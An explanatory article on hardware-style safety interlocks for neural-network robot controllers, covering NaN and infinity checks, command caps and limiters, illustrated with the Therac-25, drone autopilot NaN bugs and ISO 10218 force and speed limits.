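# Safety interlocks for learned controllers: blocking invalid outputs, capping commands and limiting their rate of change

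## What a safety interlock on a learned controller is

A safety interlock is a fixed check that can alter or block a command before it reaches the moving parts of a machine. Interlocks are older than computers. A microwave oven, for example, will not run with its door open, because the door switch breaks the circuit. A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, whose output the machine uses as its command, such as a torque for a joint or a speed for a wheel. An interlock for such a controller sits between the model and the motors and runs a few simple tests on each command.

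### The control loop

A learned controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the machine, the model turns the measurements into a command, and the actuators (the motors, valves or brakes that produce motion) carry it out. The sensors then measure the machine's new state, and the loop repeats. A command is a list of numbers, typically one for each actuator. The control period is the fixed time between commands.

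*UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a software framework for training robot controllers in simulation. According to the framework's *Sim-to-Real Overview*, when a trained model is moved to a real robot, a program on the robot must assemble the sensor readings into the same list of numbers the model received in simulation, run the model, and map the output onto the actuators.

UniLab's *G1 Whole-Body Motion Tracking on Hardware* describes the controller for one robot, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The model's input includes the joint positions of a reference motion for the robot to copy, the measured position and speed of each joint, gyroscope readings, and the model's own previous output. It outputs 29 numbers, one for each joint. Ordinary code multiplies each number by a scale factor and adds the joint's default angle to get the motor's target angle. With the scale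 of 2.0 in UniLab's exported settings, an output of 0.1 puts the target 0.2 away from the default. An output of 500 would put it 1,000 away, far beyond the reach of any joint, and nothing in this calculation would prevent that.

The model offers no protection here either, because a neural network returns an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Detachable Action Monitor (DAM), an open-source research tool that checks robot commands, is designed around the fact that the model always produces a next action, whether or not it is safe.

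One joint is enough to show how the checks work. Consider an imaginary motor, the example actuator, that accepts commands from −1 (full effort in one direction) to +1 (full effort in the other). Its control period is 10 milliseconds, so it receives 100 commands a second. It also has a rate limit: the command may change by at most 2 units per second. Per control period that comes to

2 units per second × 0.01 seconds = 0.02 units.

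A swing from −1 to +1 therefore takes at least 100 control periods, or one second.

### Five checks between the model and the motors

The interlock goes after the model's output and before the motor driver, the electronics that turn a command into electric current. It can contain five checks:

- A validity check blocks any command that contains NaN ("not a number") or infinity, the codes that computer arithmetic produces when a calculation has no usable result.
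- A magnitude cap limits how large a command can be.
- A rate limit, also called a slew limit, bounds how much the command can change per second or per control period.
- A shift detector flags a sudden change in the pattern of the outputs, even if each value is within its limits.
- A watchdog, which is a timer that trips unless it receives a valid signal in time, catches a model that has stopped, and a stall check alongside it catches one that still sends commands but makes no progress.

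These checks are "hardware-style" because they work like a switch or a fuse, even when they consist of a few lines of code. An engineer sets the limits before the machine starts, and they stay fixed while it runs. The code is short enough for one person to read in full and test at every boundary. It has no trained parameters, so a gap in the training data cannot weaken it. It accepts only numbers as input, so an instruction that causes a language-driven robot to try to swing its arm at full speed cannot change the speed limit. The checks run in every control period, even if the model produces no output.

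One alternative to putting safeguards outside the model is to train the model itself to behave safely. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, grant that such training improves a robot's typical behavior. But they argue that a well-trained model can still encounter a situation its training did not cover, or an attacker's prompt, and if the only safeguard is inside the model, nothing stops a bad output from reaching the motors. They want enforcement that is "non-bypassable at execution time". They do not think limits on motion are sufficient, since a physical filter cannot detect when context makes handing someone a knife dangerous.

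The position paper argues from the structure of the problem. The best evidence of how much independence matters comes from a forty-year-old case that involved no neural network.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government files.

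The Therac-25 had two predecessors, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were versions of older accelerators to which the makers had added a computer for convenience. The hardware could work without the computer and kept its standard interlocks. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks provided further protection. On the Therac-25, AECL used software for much of this work and decided not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards.

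In March 1986 an operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. Because of a timing error in the program, a fast correction could leave one part of the machine set for the old mode and another for the new one. The software did not check for this mismatch. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months after the accident. The same sequence of keystrokes led to a fatal overdose for a second patient at Tyler that spring.

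The Therac-20 software contained the same error, which Leveson and Turner report was found by a physicist at the University of Chicago. Whenever a new class of students started using the center's Therac-20, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. He traced it to the unusual ways the students edited settings on the console. The error killed patients on the Therac-25 but was only a nuisance on the Therac-20, because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off.

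This comparison is close to a natural experiment. The machines differed in other ways, but both had the same flaw, and the one with independent interlocks hurt nobody. AECL's eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety should never depend on software alone, and that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces these interlocks.

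The lesson needs some care when applied to learned controllers, because most of their interlocks are also software. These interlocks are independent of the model, but less independent than the Therac-20's circuits were, since a fault in the shared computer can disable both the model and the interlock. Independence from the model is still valuable, because the model is by far the most complicated part of the system and the hardest to inspect. A programmer could read the Therac-25's code and find the faulty step, whereas a network's behavior is spread over millions of trained parameters or more.

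### Clamping, tripping and warning

If the model sends a command of 1.7 to the example actuator, which accepts at most 1, an interlock can respond in several ways.

Clamping replaces the value with the nearest allowed one, so the motor receives 1.0. Tripping stops the model's commands from being accepted and puts the machine into its safe state, which might mean motors off, position held or a backup controller in charge. A check that only warns records the violation and lets the 1.7 through, which helps engineers find faults later but provides no immediate protection. Some systems can also reject a single bad command and keep accepting others from the model.

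Real systems mix these responses. According to DAM's *Safety Model*, DAM clamps joint positions and speeds that exceed their limits, but rejects movements that leave the permitted workspace. It also rejects the command if a check crashes or runs out of time. Engineers call this failing closed, whereas a check that fails open would let the command through.

PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior*, the documentation for part of a robot control package called MoveIt Pro, describes all three responses. The software receives commands from the model in batches and rejects any batch that would take the arm past its joint limits. With a simple gripper, it only clamps the target to the gripper's mechanical range, so the model can still open the gripper while it is holding something. If the model was trained with a different control period from the one in the robot's settings,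 the software issues a warning but still plays the commands at the configured speed.

Clamping keeps the machine working through a brief glitch, but it can also hide a fault. If a model outputs 1.7 a hundred times a second and the limit is 1.0, the motor receives the same commands as if the model had output 1.0. One remedy is to report the change. In LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, a setting can limit how far a single command moves the arm, and according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the function that sends the command returns the values sent to the motors. A program can then compare those values with the model's output.

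Tripping makes the fault obvious. A trip can also latch, which means it stays in force until someone or something resets it, but a reset that is too easy undoes much of the benefit. The Therac-25 shut down during the first Tyler accident. Its console displayed "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem, and an error code that the manual did not explain. The operator was used to such interruptions and pressed a single key to proceed. The beam then hit the patient, who was trying to get up from the table, a second time.

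A pause without a latch poses a different danger because the robot can start moving again on its own. When a batch of commands is late, MoveIt Pro holds the robot still and restarts it as soon as the batch arrives. PickNik warns users never to treat such a pause as a safe time to approach the robot.

### UniLab's specification

UniLab's *Hardware Safety Layers* gives a current example of the whole layer, listing seven components that should go between a model and a robot's motors.

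| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Schema check | Rejects a command with the wrong data type, the wrong number of entries, or any NaN or infinite value |
| Range clamp | Clamps each joint target to that joint's limits |
| Delta clamp | Rejects or clamps too large a change from one step to the next |
| Rate limit | Limits the rate of change, after the clamp |
| Watchdog | Holds the last safe target or enters the safe state if no fresh command arrives in time |
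| Pose monitor | Raises a fault if the robot's body tilts too far |
| Operator stop | Cuts motor torque at once when a person presses the red button |

The first five act on the stream of commands. The pose monitor uses a sensor, so it can react to a robot that is falling over even when every command looked fine. The operator stop relies on a person. Nothing on the list detects sudden shifts in the pattern of outputs, or a model that keeps sending fresh commands while the robot makes no progress.

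UniLab places the layer in a program on the robot's own computer and keeps its real-time checks out of the training code. It gives no figures for the delta clamp or the watchdog, and leaves those thresholds to whoever builds the robot's controller. It does prescribe three tests to run before anyone connects the layer to a model and motors:

1. Inject a NaN and confirm that the layer rejects the command.
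2. Inject a joint target that is out of range and confirm that the layer clamps it to the configured limits.
3. Cut off the model's output in the middle of a run and confirm that the controller enters its safe state.

Because the checks are separate from the model, a test engineer can run all of them with a dummy program in the model's place. The dummy program can output a NaN on demand, so the engineer can test the response without having to make a neural network produce one.

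The page is only a specification, though. UniLab's code for the G1 includes a simulated prototype that scales, clips and smooths the commands, but no production safety loop for real motors, so anyone who deploys a UniLab model has to build one.

### Published code without checks

Some widely available robot code has no safety interlock. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) examines software for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot commands. Gupta reports that the deployment script for OpenVLA, an open VLA, sends raw outputs to the motors with no bounds checking, and that pi0, another VLA, streams its actions over a network connection with no validation. LeRobot does have a safety step, but Gupta objects that developers can easily leave it out. According to Hugging Face, this step clamps the position of the robot's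 hand to a set workspace and checks for large jumps.

The claim about OpenVLA is right in substance but skips a step. In the sample code in OpenVLA's repository, the model predicts an action and the next command passes it straight to the robot. The deployment script, however, is a server that makes the model available over a network, and the user has to supply a separate program to drive the motors. That program may contain limits, and so may the robot's built-in electronics. Gupta's finding therefore shows that the published code provides no protection, not that robots running OpenVLA have none. A newcomer who copies the example gets only whatever protection the robot's manufacturer built in.

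MoveIt Pro shows that the omission is a choice. PickNik says the software never passes a model's raw output straight to the robot. For an arm, it checks each joint's position, speed and acceleration, looks for collisions with known objects, and stops the run if a force sensor reads above a set threshold. PickNik still advises users to stay in simulation until they trust the model, because no check can determine whether the model's next action will be reasonable.

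## Blocking NaN and infinite outputs

A validity check for NaN and infinity is useful even when a cap limits the size of commands, because caps do not handle these values reliably. Depending on the cap's code and the compiler, a NaN can pass through unchanged or come out as full power.

### How computers store NaN and infinity

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The exponent sets the number's scale as a power of two, and the fraction supplies its digits. The IEEE 754 standard, which nearly all computers follow, reserves an exponent of all ones for infinity and NaN. If the fraction is zero, the value is infinity, and the sign bit makes it positive or negative. If the fraction is anything else, the value is NaN. In hexadecimal, 1.0 is 3F800000, positive infinity is 7F800000 and a typical NaN is 7FC00000.

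Infinity mostly behaves like a very large number. Adding 1 to it gives infinity, and dividing 1 by it gives 0. Calculations with no sensible answer, such as infinity minus infinity, 0 times infinity, or 0 divided by 0, give NaN, and nearly every later calculation that uses the NaN gives NaN too. The program does not normally stop or report an error. That suits a long scientific computation, which someone can inspect at the end, but a motor must receive a usable number every 10 milliseconds.

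### How a network comes to output them

Many networks run in 16-bit arithmetic to save memory and time. The usual 16-bit format has only five exponent bits, and its largest finite value is 65,504. Multiplying 300 by 300 should give 90,000, which exceeds that limit, so the result becomes infinity. Later steps tend to turn the infinity into NaN. For example, most implementations of softmax, which converts a list of scores into proportions, begin by subtracting the largest score from all of them. If that score is infinite, subtracting it from itself gives NaN.

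Division by zero can also produce NaN or infinite outputs. Some layers divide their inputs by a measure of how much those inputs vary, which is zero if the inputs are all the same. Programmers guard against this by adding a tiny constant to the divisor, but a constant of 0.00000001 rounds to zero in the 16-bit format and so gives no protection.

A NaN can also come from a sensor. The release notes for version 1.18 of PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, list a fix for a barometer that fed NaN into an altitude correction if it published its readings too slowly. In a typical network, every unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, so one NaN reading makes the entire layer NaN.

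Finally, a memory fault can flip a single bit. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 1.0 into infinity, 1.5 into NaN, and 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is finite but absurdly large.

### Why an ordinary limit can miss NaN

NaN is not greater than 1, less than 1 or equal to 1. Intel's *Nios II Custom Instruction User Guide*, which documents floating-point hardware for one of the company's processors, gives the rule: comparisons "return false if either or both inputs are NaN". As a result, two rules that look identical behave differently:

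- Trip if the size of the command is greater than 1.
- Trip unless the size of the command is at most 1.

An interlock can trip if the size of an output is greater than a limit, or trip unless the size is at most the limit. These rules agree for every ordinary number and for infinity. If the size is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the first rule never trips and the second always does. Blender, a 3D graphics program, has a one-line fix of this kind in its code. A function that used to reject a value below 0 or above 1 now accepts a value only if it is at least 0 and at most 1, and a comment notes that this covers NaN. The same precaution applies to any threshold, including one on the score from a learned ethical evaluator.

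Sometimes the limit itself is NaN. ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software libraries, lets programmers declare an allowed range for a setting, but until a recent fix its range check accepted NaN and both infinities. If someone sets a speed cap to NaN, an interlock that trips when the commanded speed is greater than the cap will let every command through. An interlock that trips unless the speed is at most the cap will block every command, which makes the mistake obvious.

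In October 2020, a driverless race car drove into a concrete wall as soon as its test lap began. *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020) quotes a team engineer's explanation on Reddit. During an earlier lap, with a human driving, something turned the steering signal into NaN, and the steering locked fully to the right. The team had written checks, but only for valid numbers. The NaN appeared on the telemetry screens among about 1,500 other values, but the operators were watching the summary indicators, which were all green.

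The engineer did not explain how "not a number" became "fully right". Some limiters make exactly this kind of conversion.

### Three limiters, fed NaN and infinity

Take the example actuator again, with its range from −1 to +1.

A comparison clamp returns −1 if the value is below −1, returns 1 if it is above 1, and otherwise returns the value unchanged. Infinity therefore becomes 1, but both comparisons are false for NaN, so the clamp returns NaN.

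A min/max clamp does the same job in one expression, max(−1, min(x, 1)). Its result for NaN depends on the version of min and max. Microchip's *Minimum and Maximum Functions* describes a processor that has both kinds in the current IEEE standard. One kind returns NaN if either input is NaN. The other ignores the NaN and returns the number, so min(NaN, 1) is 1 and the clamp sends full effort to the motor. With this second kind, writing the clamp as min(1, max(x, −1)) gives −1, which is full effort in the opposite direction. In Python, the order of the arguments also matters. When x is NaN, min(x, 1) returns NaN but min(1, x) returns 1.

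Some programmers want a clamp to convert NaN to a number. AOMedia's *Fix NaN bypass of AVIF_CLAMP in gain map pixel clamping*, a 2026 change to an image library, replaced a comparison clamp with a min/max clamp because NaN was getting through. The new clamp turns NaN into 0, which is reasonable for a faulty pixel. But for a motor whose commands range from −1 to +1, neither limit is harmless.

Norm scaling limits all the command's components together. If the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared components) exceeds the cap, the limiter multiplies every component by the cap divided by the norm, which shrinks the command but keeps its direction. Suppose the command is (infinity, 0.3) and the cap is 1. The norm is infinite, so the scale factor is 1 divided by infinity, or 0. Since 0 times infinity is NaN and 0 times 0.3 is 0, the limiter outputs (NaN, 0), losing the valid 0.3 as well.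 If the command is (NaN, 0.3), the norm is NaN, the test "is the norm greater than 1?" is false, and the limiter passes the command through unchanged.

| Limiter | Result for NaN | Result for +infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison clamp | NaN | 1 |
| max(−1, min(x, 1)), ignoring NaN | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, max(x, −1)), ignoring NaN | −1 | 1 |
| Either min/max clamp, passing NaN on | NaN | 1 |
| Norm scaling with a cap of 1 | NaN | NaN |

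Even when an infinite output ends up as 1, it means that a calculation inside the model failed, and the other numbers in the same command probably can't be trusted either. That is a good reason to block the whole command rather than repair the one bad entry.

### The VOXL 2 drone

The min/max conversion can happen even when the programmer wrote a comparison clamp. jmltt's *Platform-Specific PX4 Bug* reports this happening on the VOXL 2, a flight computer made by the drone company ModalAI. No neural network was involved, but the faulty function was a plain limiter of the kind an interlock uses.

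The developer was flying a ModalAI drone with PX4 and steering it from an external program. The program first sent target positions and later target accelerations. In both cases it filled the unused fields of each message with NaN, which means "not set" in PX4.

*Offboard Mode with Acceleration Setpoints*, a developer's request for help, describes a drone that began to land as soon as the program switched to acceleration setpoints. The log showed that the target vertical speed had jumped to 1 meter per second, which is downward in PX4's coordinates, and the target vertical acceleration to about 9 meters per second squared. It looked like an emergency landing, but the log recorded no failsafe and no detected failure.

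The same firmware worked in simulation. *ROS2 Offboard* describes how the developer found the cause in PX4's source code. At the end of its position control step, PX4 limits the horizontal speeds with one function and the vertical speed with another. The horizontal NaNs passed through unchanged, but the vertical NaN became the drone's maximum descent speed. Because PX4 now had a numeric speed target, it switched on its speed controller instead of skipping to acceleration control, and the command to descend conflicted with every acceleration command.

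The function was an ordinary comparison clamp, and by the rules of the programming language it should have returned NaN. Eric Katzfey of ModalAI reproduced the fault and posted an analysis by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. PX4 runs on the Hexagon processor, which is part of the VOXL 2's chip. The compiler for this processor had translated the upper half of the clamp, "if the value is above the limit, return the limit", into a single instruction, sfmin, which returns the smaller of two numbers. This translation is correct and faster for ordinary numbers, but sfmin ignores NaN, so sfmin(NaN, 1.0) is 1.0. The lower half of the clamp included a test for NaN and worked properly.

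The developer repaired this by calling the clamp only if the value was finite. Katzfey put an explicit NaN test inside the clamp, so every part of PX4 that uses it benefits. ModalAI published a build with Katzfey's fix in July 2026 and submitted the change for PX4 version 1.18. *ROS2 Offboard* describes the change as a short-term fix and a newer compiler, still under study, as a possibly better one.

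A laptop test could not have found this fault, because the laptop's compiler translated the clamp correctly. UniLab's NaN-injection test is therefore much more useful when run on the robot's own computer, with the exact build that will drive the motors.

### The ArduPilot incident

ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, has a limiter that explicitly tests for NaN. When it finds one, it records an internal error called "constraining nan" and returns the midpoint of the allowed range. A 2024 quadcopter incident involving this error is less clear-cut than the VOXL 2 case.

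The operators had flown the quadcopter more than 50 times. On this flight, it was 200 meters out and 150 meters up when they commanded a turn. It turned correctly, then reported a critical internal error and switched to its return mode. It flew in the wrong direction, and changing modes did not help. During a second attempt to return, it dived at high speed. The pilot switched to a mode that relies on manual steering, regained control and landed safely.

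The log contains the internal error and, from the same moment, messages from the obstacle-avoidance function in which every value is NaN. The quadcopter reached 25 meters per second, although its configured speed was 10. The settings show that the operators had raised the threshold of a failsafe for bad position estimates. The ArduPilot developer who examined the log judged that this change had essentially disabled the failsafe.

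From the error code and a warning that appeared after landing, the developer inferred that a NaN had reached the attitude controller, which keeps the aircraft at the right angle. The developer thought the loss of control most likely came from a wrong estimate of the aircraft's heading, because the automatic modes worked again after the software reset that estimate. The developer did not establish where the NaN came from or whether it caused the heading error.

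The operators wondered whether the compass, which they had calibrated before the flight, was the cause. In *Internal Error Code 0x1000400 Rover 4.1.5*, a discussion of the same error on a ground vehicle, one user reports always seeing it after calibrating compasses but never after a restart. Calibration may therefore be involved, but this report doesn't establish what caused the quadcopter's problem. It also suggests that some users treat the error as routine, and the warning offers little protection if people have learned to ignore it.

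### When NaN is a legitimate value

PX4 deliberately uses NaN to mark unset fields. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode*, a message whose position field is not NaN is a position command, and the other fields can supplement it or stay unset. An interlock that rejected every message containing a NaN would block normal flight.

Under this convention, if a learned controller outputs NaN for a speed because a calculation failed, the autopilot will treat the speed as deliberately unset and keep flying, because nothing in the message distinguishes the two cases. The simplest fix is to check that every number in the model's raw output is finite, and to have ordinary code add the "not set" markers afterward.

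A NaN used as a marker can also be lost when commands are converted to another number format. *NANs not passing to mixer on PX4IO on actuator_controls_0* describes a PX4 setup in which NaN on a motor channel meant "disarmed". The commands were sent to a second processor as integers, which cannot represent NaN. The conversion replaced NaN with 0, the midpoint of the range, so the motor received a mid-range signal instead of the "disarmed" one. Positive infinity became the maximum signal. Validity checks have to run before the conversion, because afterward both values are ordinary numbers. The PX4 user who found the problem proposed reserving the integer 32,767 for NaN, since real commands never exceed 10,000 after scaling.

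### Compilers that delete the test

Programmers usually test for NaN with the standard function isnan, but it stops working under some compiler settings. For example, GCC's -ffast-math option speeds up arithmetic partly by assuming that no value is ever NaN or infinite. Under that assumption isnan is always false, so the compiler can remove both the check and the code that should run when a NaN is found.

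The bug report *isnan fails with -ffast-math* (Schaeffer, 2014) describes a fluid-dynamics program that should never produce NaN but ought to stop if it did. Its isnan check worked in one version of GCC and failed in the next. A GCC developer replied that `-ffast-math` is "basically a promise that isinf and isnan always return false". A suggested workaround, testing whether the value differs from itself, also failed. The same option can defeat a limit check written to catch NaN. "Trip unless the value is at most 1" trips on NaN, while "trip if the value is greater than 1" does not. They agree on every other value, so a compiler that assumes NaN never occurs may replace the first with the second.

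Nutrient's *Understanding fast-math* describes how the software company's code used NaN to mark invalid values and worked for years with fast-math on, until a compiler update broke its NaN checks. *Should isnan be optimized out in fast-math mode?*, a proposal to the developers of the LLVM compiler, argued for keeping the test and pointed out that Intel's and Microsoft's compilers already kept it.

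An interlock can avoid floating-point comparisons altogether by looking at the exponent bits. The code treats the 32 bits of the number as an integer, keeps only the eight exponent bits, and blocks the command if all eight are ones:

(bits AND 7F800000) = 7F800000

This one test catches NaN and both infinities and accepts every finite number. For the usual 16-bit format, the constant is 7C00. Compiling the interlock without -ffast-math is still prudent, because an optimizer could in principle recognize the pattern and remove this test too.

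### One NaN in a filter

Robot software often smooths a model's outputs to reduce jitter. A common smoothing filter computes

new output = (1 − α) × previous output + α × new command

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2, the commands are steady at 0.5, and a single faulty command of 100 arrives. The filter's output jumps to 20.4, but each later command shrinks the error by a fifth. After 50 more control periods, or half a second, the error is below 0.001. If the faulty command is NaN instead, the output becomes NaN, and so does every output after it, because each one includes the previous output. The filter never recovers, however good the later commands are.

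Turning the smoothing off may not help. UniLab's exported settings for the G1 robot set α to 1, which makes the filter pass each command unchanged as long as the values are finite. But the formula still multiplies the previous output by 0, and 0 times NaN is NaN. Unless the code skips the calculation when α is 1, a NaN will persist just as it does with smoothing on.

If the validity check comes after such a filter, it will block the NaN and then every later command. That is safe if the machine has a good safe state, but it turns a 10-millisecond glitch into a complete stop. Placing the check before the filter keeps the NaN out of it.

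Some models, such as the G1 controller, receive their own previous output as an input. If the interlock blocks a NaN but the program still feeds the raw output back to the model, the next output will almost certainly be NaN too. The program should instead feed back a finite value, such as the command it actually sent. A NaN can also persist in a network's internal memory, which must be cleared before the model can resume.

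This persistence has occurred in aircraft. Before PX4 version 1.18, according to its release notes, a single attitude command with invalid values could disable a multicopter's attitude control until someone restarted the autopilot. A team testing a winged drone with an earlier version of PX4 lost it in a dive just after switching flight modes. In the log, a running total that the pitch controller uses to correct lasting errors was NaN from the first record after the switch onward. On a successful flight with the same procedure, some other values were briefly NaN but the running total was not. The team then found the same pattern in an earlier crash, the subject of *During Mission Mode the VTOL Disintegrated after a Large Roll maneuver*, in which the aircraft rolled steadily to 80 degrees and broke up in the air. They suspected that the running total was the direct cause but could not identify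 what produced the first NaN. Their plotting tools made the search harder because a line on a graph disappears when its value becomes NaN, just as it does when the data stop.

### Values that are wrong but finite

The validity check catches every NaN and infinity that reaches it, but many faults never produce either, and some NaNs and infinities are turned into ordinary numbers before they reach the check. Many controllers end with a function called tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It turns positive infinity into exactly 1, a valid command for full effort. Another common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and some versions also replace NaN with zero. If a bad sensor reading makes a whole layer NaN, these versions turn it into zeros, and the model calculates a normal-looking command that has nothing to do with its surroundings.

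Sensor faults can also produce finite numbers, which a check for NaN and infinity does not catch. According to PX4's notes for version 1.18, the software had published invalid gyroscope samples as the largest possible negative rotation, and a distance sensor had reported 8.19 meters when it had no valid reading. A memory fault that flips the sign bit of a command also leaves a finite number. It turns 0.5 into −0.5, which is well within the actuator's range but drives the motor the wrong way.

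## Capping the size of a command

A magnitude cap stops commands that are finite but far too large, such as the 1.7 × 10³⁸ that a flipped bit can produce. For a single motor, the cap is one number in each direction. Most commands have several components, and there are two common ways to shrink such a command when it is too large.

### Component clamps and norm scaling

A component clamp applies the min/max formula to each component uᵢ separately, with that component's own lower limit lᵢ and upper limit hᵢ:

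max(lᵢ, min(uᵢ, hᵢ))

Norm scaling multiplies every component by the same factor:

min(1, cap / norm)

If the norm is within the cap, the factor is 1 and the command stays as it was.

Suppose the command is (3, 4) and its norm is capped at 2.5. The norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the command is scaled by 2.5/5 = 0.5 to give (1.5, 2), which points in the same direction, 53 degrees from the first axis. Clamping each component to 2.5 instead gives (2.5, 2.5), which points at 45 degrees and has a norm of 3.5, still above the cap. A third method finds the factor each component needs to fit its own range, then scales all the components by the smallest of these factors.

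| Method | Result | Direction | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | (3, 4) | 53° | 5 |
| Norm scaling, cap 2.5 | (1.5, 2) | 53° | 2.5 |
| Component clamp at 2.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | 45° | 3.5 |
| Common factor, each component at most 2.5 | (1.875, 2.5) | 53° | 3.1 |

The component clamp and norm scaling each satisfy their own limit with the smallest possible change, as measured by the norm of the difference. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) applies the same principle to limits such as the distance to a wall. Its "safety layer" makes the smallest correction that should keep the machine within them. Unlike a fixed cap, the layer relies on a trained network to predict the effect of each command.

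Clamping suits independent components, such as the torques of motors with separate ratings. Scaling suits components that together describe a direction, such as the forward and sideways speeds of a wheeled robot or the joint speeds of an arm. Slowing all the arm's joints by the same factor slows the hand without changing its direction of motion.

An experiment with safety filters suggests that a learned controller can perform much better when a filter preserves its direction of motion. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space. With a filter that slowed the arm along the model's chosen path, the model completed the task in 80 percent of runs. With a filter that steered the arm away from the person, success fell to 43 percent, because the detours often led to positions missing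 from the training data. Neither filter was a simple cap, so the result supports scaling commands down only by analogy. The model also received only camera images and joint angles, so it had no direct measure of the arm's speed. A controller that does receive joint speeds, such as UniLab's for the G1, might handle the slowing less well.

Scaling lets one bad component shrink all the good ones. With a cap of 1, the command (100, 0.3) becomes roughly (1, 0.003). The flipped bit causes a worse failure, because squaring 1.7 × 10³⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic gives infinity. The norm is then infinite, the scaling factor is 0 and the whole command becomes zero, so an arm that needs torque to hold itself up would drop. The interlock should therefore check that both the command and its norm are finite. Scaling also makes no sense for absolute joint angles, since it would pull the robot toward the pose where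 every angle is zero.

A command's norm is meaningless when its components have different units, because it changes with the choice of units. If a robot's command is 0.5 meters per second forward and 2 radians per second of turning, its norm is about 2.1. With the forward speed in millimeters per second, the same command has a norm of about 500. Dividing each component by its own limit before taking the norm removes the units, so a value of 1 means that a component is at its limit.

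A norm cap and per-joint caps permit different commands. Seven joints at 1 each satisfy a per-joint cap of 1, but the norm of that command is √7, or about 2.65. A norm cap of 1 would cut each joint to about 0.38. Raising the norm cap to 2.65 would let all seven joints run at 1, but it would also let a single joint run at 2.65. Both caps can be applied together if the robot needs both limits.

### Caps from motor ratings

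A motor's rating is the most direct source for a cap. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a training pipeline for the Booster T1 humanoid. The developers measured how much torque each actuator can deliver at each speed and took the limits from the bend in that curve, which gave 60 newton-meters for the knee joint, 45 for hip pitch and 25 for the waist. They built these limits into the simulator so that the model trained with the same limits as the real motors.

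A cap at the rating usually doesn't reduce performance until a task needs full power. In *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot with a torque cap of 18 newton-meters made every jump with a target height between 0.5 and 1.1 meters. It began to fail at higher targets, where it reached the torque limit. However, 1.1 meters was also the highest target in its training, so the cap may not be the only cause.

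Copying caps by hand from an existing settings file can introduce errors. UniLab exports the joint limits from the training setup to a file for developers to load into the robot's controller.

### Caps from safety standards

A cap meant to protect people has to be based on what a body can tolerate or how quickly the machine can stop, because a motor's rating protects only the motor. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the finished installation.

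*New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains a new category in Part 1, the Class I robot, which has moving parts of at most 10 kilograms, a top tool speed of 250 millimeters per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons. A University of Mainz study found that 50 newtons is below the onset of pain for every body area tested. The robot must meet these limits by its construction, without any safety function, so a software cap cannot turn a stronger robot into a Class I robot. For the stronger Class II robots, 250 millimeters per second is the "reduced speed" setting.

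Part 2 of the standard, ISO (2025), absorbed an earlier document on robots that share space with people and now contains requirements for limiting power and force. An annex gives limits for two kinds of contact. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) defines quasi-static contact as contact in which the robot traps a body part, and transient contact as contact in which the body part can recoil. The annex is based on pain thresholds for 29 body regions. According to Robotiq, which makes robot grippers, the annex allows a quasi-static force of up to 140 newtons on hands and fingers. The annex is non-binding guidance, but Robotiq says the industry treats the values as the benchmark.

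Turning a contact limit into a speed cap takes another step. Römer and colleagues limited the energy with which their robot could touch a person's hand to 0.265 joules if the hand could recoil, and 0.014 joules if it was trapped. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, so

maximum speed = √(2 × energy / mass)

If the arm behaves like a 4-kilogram object at the point of contact, the speed cap is 0.36 meters per second for a free hand and 0.08 for a trapped one. This effective mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compares the standard's constant estimate, which gives one speed cap for each body region, with a pose-dependent estimate, whose cap changes as the arm moves.

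The cap may also depend on how quickly the machine can stop. ISO (2025) includes functions in Part 1 that limit a robot's stopping time and distance. A machine that brakes at 2 meters per second squared needs 25 centimeters to stop from 1 meter per second, but only about 6 centimeters from half that speed. In both cases, it also travels some distance before the brakes engage.

All these speed limits apply to the robot's hand or tool, but the model may command the joints. If the hand is 1 meter from a turning joint, 250 millimeters per second corresponds to 0.25 radians per second. If the arm folds so that the hand is half a meter away, it corresponds to 0.5 radians per second. A fixed joint cap has to assume the worst pose and allow for several joints turning at once. Otherwise, the interlock must calculate the hand's speed from the current pose, which makes it more complex.

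ISO 10218 applies to industrial workplaces. It excludes consumer products, medical robots and service robots that the public can approach, so a household robot needs limits from another source.

### Caps from demonstrations: conformal calibration

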